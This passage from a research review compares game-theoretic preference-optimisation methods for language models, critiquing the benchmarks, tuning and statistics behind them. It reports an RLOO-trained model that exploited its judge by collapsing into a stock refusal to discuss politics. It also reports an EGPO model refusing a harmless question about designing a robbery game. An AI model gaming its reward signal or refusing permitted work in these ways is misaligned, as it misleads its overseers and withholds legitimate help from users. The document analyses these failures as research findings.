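Pásztor and colleagues used a newer half-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, to compare Nash-MD-PG with RLOO, a reinforcement-learning method that compares each sampled response's reward with the average reward of the others. They trained both methods for 1,000 steps and chose each method's settings by its results against the starting model. This avoids the uneven selection in Calandriello and colleagues' test, although the search still covered 45 combinations of settings for Nash-MD-PG and only nine for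 RLOO.

Nash-MD-PG scored 72.1% against the starting model, and RLOO scored 59.3% against the same model. Nash-MD-PG scored 60.7% against RLOO. The preference function that supplied the training signal also judged the outputs, as in the language-model runs of Liu and colleagues, so a model could score well by exploiting that function's errors.

That seems to have happened to RLOO, which Pásztor and colleagues found had collapsed to a stock apology for being unable to discuss politics. Such an answer is short and simple, so it beat the starting model 89% of the time on complexity and 85% on verbosity. It won only 32% of the time on helpfulness. The researchers had selected this model because it had the highest average over the five attributes among the RLOO settings, so their selection rule did not penalise the collapse.

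The 60.7% for Nash-MD-PG therefore means its answers won about three of the five attributes, on average, against a badly degenerate opponent. This result is some evidence that training against a changing opponent can avoid collapse. But each method had only one selected model, so the learning rate, the weak KL penalty (τ = 0.001) or chance could also explain the difference.

The Nash-MD-PG model may also be flawed. Pásztor and colleagues used the TRL library and trained adapters instead of the full weights, a combination affected by the bug described in the section on Nash-MD. If their version of the library had the bug, their runs with five different values of λ were all self-play. Their best value, 0.75, would then be meaningless, which could explain why it is so far from the range that worked for Munos and colleagues.

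Pásztor and colleagues also tested whether the models' answers were usefully varied. They drew up to five answers per prompt and compared the best score on each attribute with the best from the same number of starting-model answers. RLOO's average fell from 59.4% with one answer to 33.8% with five. Nash-MD-PG also did worse as the number of answers rose, because the starting model gained more from the extra answers. An equilibrium policy may randomise in theory, but the trained model's answers were evidently not varied enough to keep its lead.

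StackelbergGDA's Leader roughly tied with Nash-MD-PG, winning 50.3% of the time. Its Follower won 59.4% of the time, but needed a second generation to improve the first answer. Nash-MD-PG's attempts to improve its own answers in the same way won only 49.3% of the time, so the extra generation helps only if the model has learned to use it.

### Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization

The largest recent comparison extends the game to more than two players. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization*, argue that a single opponent represents varied preferences poorly and can make training oscillate. In their method, MNPO, each of n policies plays against all the others. The update for player i is

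π_i^new(y) ∝ [ Π_{j≠i} π_j(y) ]^(1/(n−1)) exp( η/(n−1) · Σ_{j≠i} P(y ≻ π_j) )

The first factor is a geometric average of the opponents' policies, and the exponent contains the average win rate against them. If all players share the same preference function and start from the same policy, their policies stay identical. Both averages then equal their values for a single opponent, so the formula becomes plain mirror descent for any number of players. The average policy therefore has the usual convergence guarantee, at a rate of 1/√T.

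The practical version, TD-MNPO, trains one model and uses its earlier checkpoints as the other players. Its loss compares the log-probability gap between a winning and a losing response with a weighted sum of the same gap under those checkpoints:

[ log( π(y_w)/π(y_l) ) − Σ_j w_j log( π_{t−j}(y_w)/π_{t−j}(y_l) ) − target ]²

This is the squared form of the loss. INPO is the special case with two anchors, the current policy and the reference. The compared responses still come from the current policy, so the older checkpoints act mainly as anchors that restrain the update.

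Such anchors can slow the outward spiral of mirror descent but do not stop it. With half the weight on the current policy and half on the previous one, linearising the update in the three-response game gives a divergence that grows by a factor of about 1 + 0.0015η² per step near the equilibrium, compared with 1 + 0.01η² for plain mirror descent. Convergence still requires an anchor on the fixed reference policy.

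Wu and colleagues trained Gemma-2-9B-it, a nine-billion-parameter Google model, for three rounds. GPT-5-mini judged the results on three benchmarks of open-ended instructions. AlpacaEval 2 corrects its win rate for the judge's preference for long answers. The Arena-Hard figures are uncorrected win rates, and MT-Bench gives a score out of ten.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
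| Starting model | 50.15 | 44.97 | 6.49 |
| DPO | 54.35 | 45.63 | 6.87 |
| SimPO | 55.16 | 45.04 | 6.87 |
| SPPO | 55.97 | 43.89 | 6.86 |
| INPO | 56.09 | 48.03 | 6.95 |
| TD-MNPO | 57.27 | 52.26 | 7.03 |

DPO is the closest comparison here to reward-model RLHF, because the two have the same optimum. INPO scored 1.7 points higher than DPO on AlpacaEval 2 and 2.4 points higher on Arena-Hard. TD-MNPO scored 2.9 and 6.6 points higher than DPO on the same benchmarks. Longer answers may account for part of the 6.6-point gain, because Arena-Hard has no length correction.

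DPO trained on a fixed dataset, while INPO and TD-MNPO generated new responses between rounds. The new responses alone could explain a difference of this size. The comparison doesn't include online reinforcement learning from a reward model, the baseline that would separate the effect of new responses from the effect of the equilibrium objective.

The experiment could not show a benefit from handling cycles, because the preferences for TD-MNPO came from ArmoRM, a reward model that scores each answer. Preferences based on scores cannot form a cycle, and their unregularised equilibrium is the highest-scoring answer, as in RLHF. Any gain has to come from the training procedure, such as the use of fresh responses or the way old checkpoints restrain the policy.

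Wu and colleagues also repeated the comparison with three different judges. Their scores appear to come from AlpacaEval 2, and the ranges are standard deviations over three runs.

| Judge | DPO | INPO | MNPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-1106-preview | 48.32 ± 1.26 | 49.30 ± 0.95 | 54.05 ± 1.58 |
| GPT-4.1 | 43.87 ± 0.45 | 47.78 ± 0.14 | 49.21 ± 0.14 |
| GPT-5-mini | 53.98 ± 0.34 | 56.16 ± 0.06 | 57.20 ± 0.09 |

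All three judges rank the methods in the same order, but INPO's lead over DPO ranges from 1.0 to 3.9 points, and the smallest lead is within the variation between runs. The deviations of 0.06 and 0.09 are so small that the runs probably repeated only the evaluation. If so, they don't measure how much the results would change if the models were retrained.

The AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 53.3 with one player to 54.3 with two and 57.3 with three, but only to 57.4 with four. Wu and colleagues count INPO as having three players, so the number of players doesn't explain TD-MNPO's 1.2-point lead over it. They searched over six values for each of TD-MNPO's history weights and five for η, but ran INPO with the settings from its own paper.

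On seven tests of instruction following, knowledge and common sense, TD-MNPO averaged 71.1 and DPO 70.7, but DPO is slightly ahead without GPQA, a test of science questions. Wu and colleagues point out that TD-MNPO was the only method in the table above to score above zero on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. It scored 3.33%, which is one problem out of 30.

A second version, HT-MNPO, gives each player a different reward model. This can represent conflicting standards, but the game is no longer constant-sum and the convergence guarantee no longer applies. The three resulting models scored between 56.0 and 59.6 on AlpacaEval 2. They learned from three reward models, so their results are not directly comparable with DPO's.

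### Work in 2026 and deployed models

DENPO, the practical method that Nan and colleagues developed for language models in 2026, adds another confound because it both seeks an equilibrium and deliberately explores. Exploration can also help a reward-based method, so DENPO could outperform RLHF because of its exploration rather than the equilibrium.

The published comparisons provide little evidence about the largest models. Most of the Nash-MD and IPO-MD researchers worked at Google DeepMind, which also develops Gemini, but the tests above used small research models. Wu and colleagues name InstructGPT, Claude and Gemini as deployed systems built on Bradley-Terry reward models, but they cite papers from 2022 and 2023, which don't show how the developers train their current models.

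## Equilibrium methods compared with one another

In games small enough to compute exploitability exactly, EGPO and Nash Mirror Prox each beat Nash-MD. They also beat it in language-model tests, but the loss, sampling and settings often mattered more in those tests than the algorithm did. The researchers who ran each of these tests had also invented the winning method.

### Exact updates on ten responses

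Zhou and colleagues first tested EGPO on random games with ten responses. They drew each pair's preference probability uniformly between 0 and 1, gave every method exact win rates, and tracked the regularised duality gap down to 10⁻⁶.

EGPO's gap fell in a straight line on a logarithmic scale, as expected under linear convergence. Nash-MD's gap levelled off because its mixed opponent shifts the equilibrium. Regularised mirror descent nearly matched EGPO at larger values of τ but did worse at τ = 0.01. Online IPO, which draws its pairs from the current policy, did not converge linearly even with exact gradients, and Nash-MD-PG converged only when τ was large.

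The settings put Nash-MD at a disadvantage. Zhou and colleagues used a mixture weight of λ = 0.125, which had worked well for summarisation, but the theorem sets λ = ητ, which would be 0.0002 at τ = 0.01 and their printed step size of η = 0.02. The shift in the policy is roughly proportional to λ and the gap to λ², so the theorem's weight would have put the plateau several hundred thousand times lower.

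All the methods also shared one step size η at each τ. Linearising the updates at τ = 0.01 and η = 0.02 shows that, near the equilibrium, EGPO's gap can shrink at most about 30% faster per iteration than mirror descent's. EGPO computes win rates twice per iteration, so mirror descent would still need fewer win-rate computations. A larger step size would favour EGPO, because mirror descent becomes unstable first. A fairer test would tune η for each method and count win-rate computations.

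### One network for many games

Tiapkin and colleagues made the problem harder by giving each prompt its own game with 100 responses. Each prompt is a 2 × 2 matrix of random numbers, and a fixed formula uses the matrix to set every preference probability in the game. A single network takes the prompt as input and plays all of these games.

For the first 500 steps, Nash Mirror Prox did no better than online IPO. From about 1,000 steps it led every other method, and its lead grew in the longer runs of up to 50,000 steps. Its results also varied less across the ten random seeds. Online DPO diverged. Tiapkin and colleagues concluded that EGPO's look-ahead was not enough to stabilise training.

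| | Zhou and colleagues | Tiapkin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Responses | 10 | 100 |
| Games per run | one | a new one for each prompt |
| Policy | one parameter per response | one network for all prompts |
| Updates | exact | Adam, on batches of 128 games |
| τ | 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Best method | EGPO | Nash Mirror Prox, after about 1,000 steps |

The two results are compatible. In the tabular game, EGPO's trial policy is a full step ahead for every response. But Adam moves each weight by roughly the learning rate, 0.001 here, so the trial policy is almost the same as the current one and playing against it changes little. Updates for other prompts can easily disturb the policy more than the look-ahead corrects it.

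Nash Mirror Prox's slow target averages over many steps instead of one. As κ decreases, the averaging window grows from roughly the last 100 steps at step 1,000 to the last 5,000 at step 50,000. At the start, κ is close to 1, so the method is nearly plain self-play, which has the same expected update direction as online IPO. This probably explains why Nash Mirror Prox's advantage took time to appear.

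### EGPO on safety prompts

For their language-model test, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of Google's gemma-2-2b-it as the preference model and another as the reference policy. They trained every method with τ = 0.1 for ten epochs on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset with many harmful or borderline requests. They picked each method's two best checkpoints by win rate against the reference and compared them on 100 test prompts, with ten responses per prompt. The ranges below cover the four pairings of checkpoints.

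| Method | Best win rate over the reference | EGPO's win rate over the method |
|---|---|---|
| EGPO | 77.4% | |
| Nash-MD | 72.9% | 53.3–56.0% |
| Regularised mirror descent | 72.8% | 56.4–57.9% |
| MPO | 71.9% | 50.6–53.1% |
| Online IPO | 66.8% | 64.8–66.2% |
| Nash-MD-PG | 55.2% | 73.6–74.2% |

The largest gap between neighbouring rows is between online IPO and Nash-MD-PG, but the most informative comparison is between Nash-MD and Nash-MD-PG, two implementations of the same idea. They differ by almost 18 points, about four times EGPO's lead over Nash-MD. Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to the single-step IPO loss, but the two versions also sampled responses differently. The adapter bug in TRL does not explain the difference, because Zhou and colleagues had fixed it in their copy.

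The source of the compared pairs also mattered, and it is the main difference between regularised mirror descent and online IPO. Drawing pairs from the flattened distribution instead of the current policy was associated with a six-point gain, larger than EGPO's gain from its lookahead step.

EGPO, Nash-MD and regularised mirror descent give the cleanest comparison because they share a loss and a way of sampling pairs, and differ only in the opponent. Compared with regularised mirror descent, Nash-MD's mixed opponent made almost no difference to the win rate over the reference policy, while EGPO's trial opponent added about 4.5 points.

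EGPO may have used more computation to reach this result. If both of its updates use the same batch of prompts, an EGPO epoch takes about twice as much computation as an epoch of mirror descent or Nash-MD. The next table therefore compares EGPO with the other two methods after they have run for twice as many epochs as EGPO.

| EGPO epochs | EGPO | Epochs for the others | Mirror descent | Nash-MD |
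|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62.5% | 2 | 63.3% | 61.3% |
| 2 | 70.3% | 4 | 68.0% | 68.4% |
| 3 | 74.4% | 6 | 72.8% | 70.8% |
| 4 | 75.7% | 8 | 71.8% | 72.8% |
| 5 | 76.9% | 10 | 70.7% | 72.9% |

EGPO stays ahead from the second row on, so the extra computation does not explain all of its advantage. But EGPO reached 62.5% in the first epoch and mirror descent 55.5%, although in theory the two methods start with almost identical steps. EGPO's early progress looks like mirror descent at double speed. The optimiser could cause this if the trial gradients update its running averages or advance its 1,000-step warm-up.

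The regularised game has one equilibrium, so two models that had both reached it would tie head-to-head. EGPO's 57% win rate against mirror descent therefore means that at least one of them was still some distance from the equilibrium, or that the network could not represent it. These win rates measure progress within ten epochs, and longer training could narrow the gaps.

Zhou and colleagues give no error bars. The intervals in Tiapkin and colleagues' language-model test imply that the judge's probability varies by about 0.28 between prompts. If the spread is the same here, a three-standard-error interval would be between ±3 and ±8 points, depending on how similar the ten results for each prompt are. EGPO's lead over MPO could easily be due to chance, and its lead over Nash-MD might be too. Its leads over online IPO and Nash-MD-PG are too large to be due to chance, though each method was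 trained only once, so the variation between runs is unknown.

### MPO and Nash-MD swap places

MPO beat Nash-MD in 50.8 to 53.6% of direct comparisons but did slightly worse than Nash-MD against the reference. Zhou and colleagues call this non-transitive behaviour, but both models beat the reference, so the results don't form a cycle. All the models fall into a consistent order, with EGPO first, then MPO, Nash-MD, mirror descent, online IPO, Nash-MD-PG and the reference.

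A single score per model fits the results poorly. The better MPO checkpoint beat the reference 71.9% of the time, and one Nash-MD checkpoint beat it 72.8% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, MPO should then win 48.9% of comparisons with that Nash-MD checkpoint, but it won 53.6%. This difference of about five points is weak evidence against a single score, because the comparison used only 100 prompts.

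Models can form a real cycle even when preferences don't cycle on any one prompt. Suppose models X, Y and Z rank X-Y-Z on one prompt, Y-Z-X on a second and Z-X-Y on a third. Then X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, each on two prompts out of three. Yet every prompt has a clear best answer, so the equilibrium policy can give that answer without randomising.

### Nash Mirror Prox on general prompts

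Tiapkin and colleagues started from Gemma-2-2B and trained each method for one epoch on 60,000 prompts from the RLHFlow collection. A preference model of the same size supplied the training signal. A nine-billion-parameter model judged the results on 5,000 other prompts. The ranges are three standard errors.

| Opponent | Nash Mirror Prox's win rate |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 87.2 ± 0.8% |
| Nash-MD | 64.0 ± 1.2% |
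| Online DPO | 56.1 ± 1.2% |
| Self-play without the target | 53.8 ± 1.2% |
| Online IPO | 52.9 ± 1.2% |

Prompt sampling cannot explain these leads, but the intervals don't include variation between training runs. The lead over online IPO is also smaller than the effect of changing κ, since Nash Mirror Prox with κ = 0.1 beat the same method with κ = 0.5 in 53.4% of comparisons.

The search for settings also favoured Nash Mirror Prox, for which Tiapkin and colleagues tried 18 combinations, compared with 12 for Nash-MD and six for online IPO. They tried two learning rates and three values of τ for every method, and for Nash-MD they also varied λ. They used the nine-billion-parameter judge both to choose the finalists and to rank them.

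The best runs of Nash Mirror Prox, online IPO and Nash-MD all used τ = 0.0001, the lowest value tested. A plain win rate does not penalise a model for moving away from the reference, so weak regularisation helps in this comparison. Self-play and online DPO did best at τ = 0.001, so the best runs did not all target the same regularised equilibrium.

A lack of computation does not explain Nash-MD's poor result. A full cycle of training and evaluation on eight A100 GPUs took about 24 hours for Nash-MD, compared with an average of 9.5 hours for the other methods. Nash-MD probably took longer because sampling from the mixture requires running two models at every token.

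Online IPO beat the policy-gradient version of Nash-MD in 61.2% of comparisons here and in 61.2 to 62.3% in Zhou and colleagues' test, although the two papers used different data, judges and values of τ. Calandriello and colleagues' summarisation results also favoured online IPO. This is the best-replicated finding among the methods, but it concerns the loss more than the equilibrium. Online IPO and self-play, which have the same expected gradient direction, tied at 50.4 ± 1.2%.

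Zhou and colleagues did not test Nash Mirror Prox, and Tiapkin and colleagues left EGPO out of their language-model test. Nash Mirror Prox's 64% over Nash-MD cannot be compared with EGPO's 53 to 56%, because EGPO was tested against the much stronger IPO version of Nash-MD.

### What the judges reward

Zhou and colleagues used the same preference model to train the policies and to judge them. This is a reasonable way to test which algorithm best solves the game it was given, but it does not show that people would prefer the answers. In one test prompt, a user asks how to design the escape in a game about robbing a convenience store. MPO's model sketched some game mechanics. EGPO's model replied that this would be a crime and told the user not to play with "dangerous and illegal items". That reply misreads the question, but it may still score well with a judge trained partly on safety data.

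Tiapkin and colleagues used a separate judge, which makes it harder for a policy to win by exploiting quirks of the network that trained it. However, they fitted both networks to the same dataset by the same method, so the two probably share many errors.

*Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (Tsai, Nanda and colleagues, 2026) discusses a related bias, citing work by Li and colleagues on judges that favour models trained on output from the judge or a related model. The average favouritism score was about 24% when the judge had generated the training data, and 3 to 9% when the judge and the model that generated the data only belonged to the same family. These figures are for generated text, so they may not carry over exactly to preference labels.

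### An independent re-implementation

Tsai and colleagues also reimplemented Direct Nash Optimization (DNO), which Rosset and colleagues introduced in 2024, providing a rare outside check on an equilibrium method. DNO's exact form is mirror descent without the pull toward a fixed reference. The practical form samples several responses per prompt, adds one from a stronger teacher model, has a language model rate them all, and applies the DPO loss to pairs with clearly different ratings. Because each response gets a single rating, this version cannot represent cyclic preferences.

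Three rounds raised Llama 3.1 8B's length-corrected win rate against GPT-4o from 31.7% to 45.3%, and Mistral 7B's from 6.8% to 18.4%. GPT-4o was the teacher, the rater and the judge, and each result comes from one run. In a separate set of runs, removing the teacher's responses, removing older data and accepting only pairs that the teacher won each lowered the result by 6 to 10 points. Varying the number of sampled responses changed the result by at most 2.1 points.

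Tsai and colleagues also ran SPPO and online DPO as baselines, tuning only the learning rate, and both produced models worse than the starting model. They draw no conclusions about those methods, but a less careful paper could have presented the same runs as a large victory for DNO. Any comparison in which researchers tune their own method more than its rivals risks overstating that method's advantage.

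### Testing exploitability

A round robin compares a model only with the other entrants. In the three-response game, the policy that always answers A would win a tournament against the regularised equilibrium at τ = 0.1 and the uniform policy, even though it is the most exploitable of the three. Its weakness would show only if the tournament also included a policy that always answers C.

To find such a rival for a language model, a researcher would freeze the finished model π and train a new model against it. Since π no longer changes, P(y ≻ π) is a fixed score, and the problem is ordinary reinforcement learning. Apart from sampling error, the rival's win rate on new prompts, minus one half, is a lower bound on exploitability, because a better-trained rival might win more. The researcher would therefore need to train several rivals against each frozen model, from different starting points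 and with the same budget. Training rivals against a model with a known weakness would show whether the search is strong enough to find it.

Training three rivals to look for weaknesses in the policy from each of the five methods that Tiapkin and colleagues tested would take roughly six days on their hardware, at about 9.5 hours a run. Neither they nor Zhou and colleagues ran such a test on their language models. Nan and colleagues train an explorer for ENPO that also looks for weaknesses, but it does so while the policy is still being trained.

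A rival can also win by fooling the judge. People or a different judge would have to check its answers, and a KL penalty would keep it close to plausible text. With that penalty, the closed form for the best response gives the answer directly:

regularised exploitability = τ log E_{y∼π_ref}[ exp( P(y ≻ π)/τ ) ] + τ KL(π‖π_ref) − 1/2

For the uniform policy in the three-response game at τ = 0.1, this is 0.012. For a language model, a researcher could estimate it prompt by prompt from samples of the reference policy, without training anything. Missing good responses from the sample lowers the estimate, and noise in the win rates raises it. At Zhou and colleagues' τ of 0.1, the largest weight in the average is at most e^10 (about 22,000) times the smallest, so a large sample might be enough. At Tiapkin and colleagues' τ of 0.0001, the single best response in the sample would determine the estimate,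 so training a rival is the more practical test.

Either measure can still hide failures if researchers report only an average over prompts. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* makes this objection to Nash-MD, MPO and EGPO, since all three maximise an average. It replaces the average win rate with a measure that gives bad outcomes more weight, and reports better safety results with no significant loss in win rate. For exploitability, researchers could similarly report the rival's win rate separately for different kinds of prompt.
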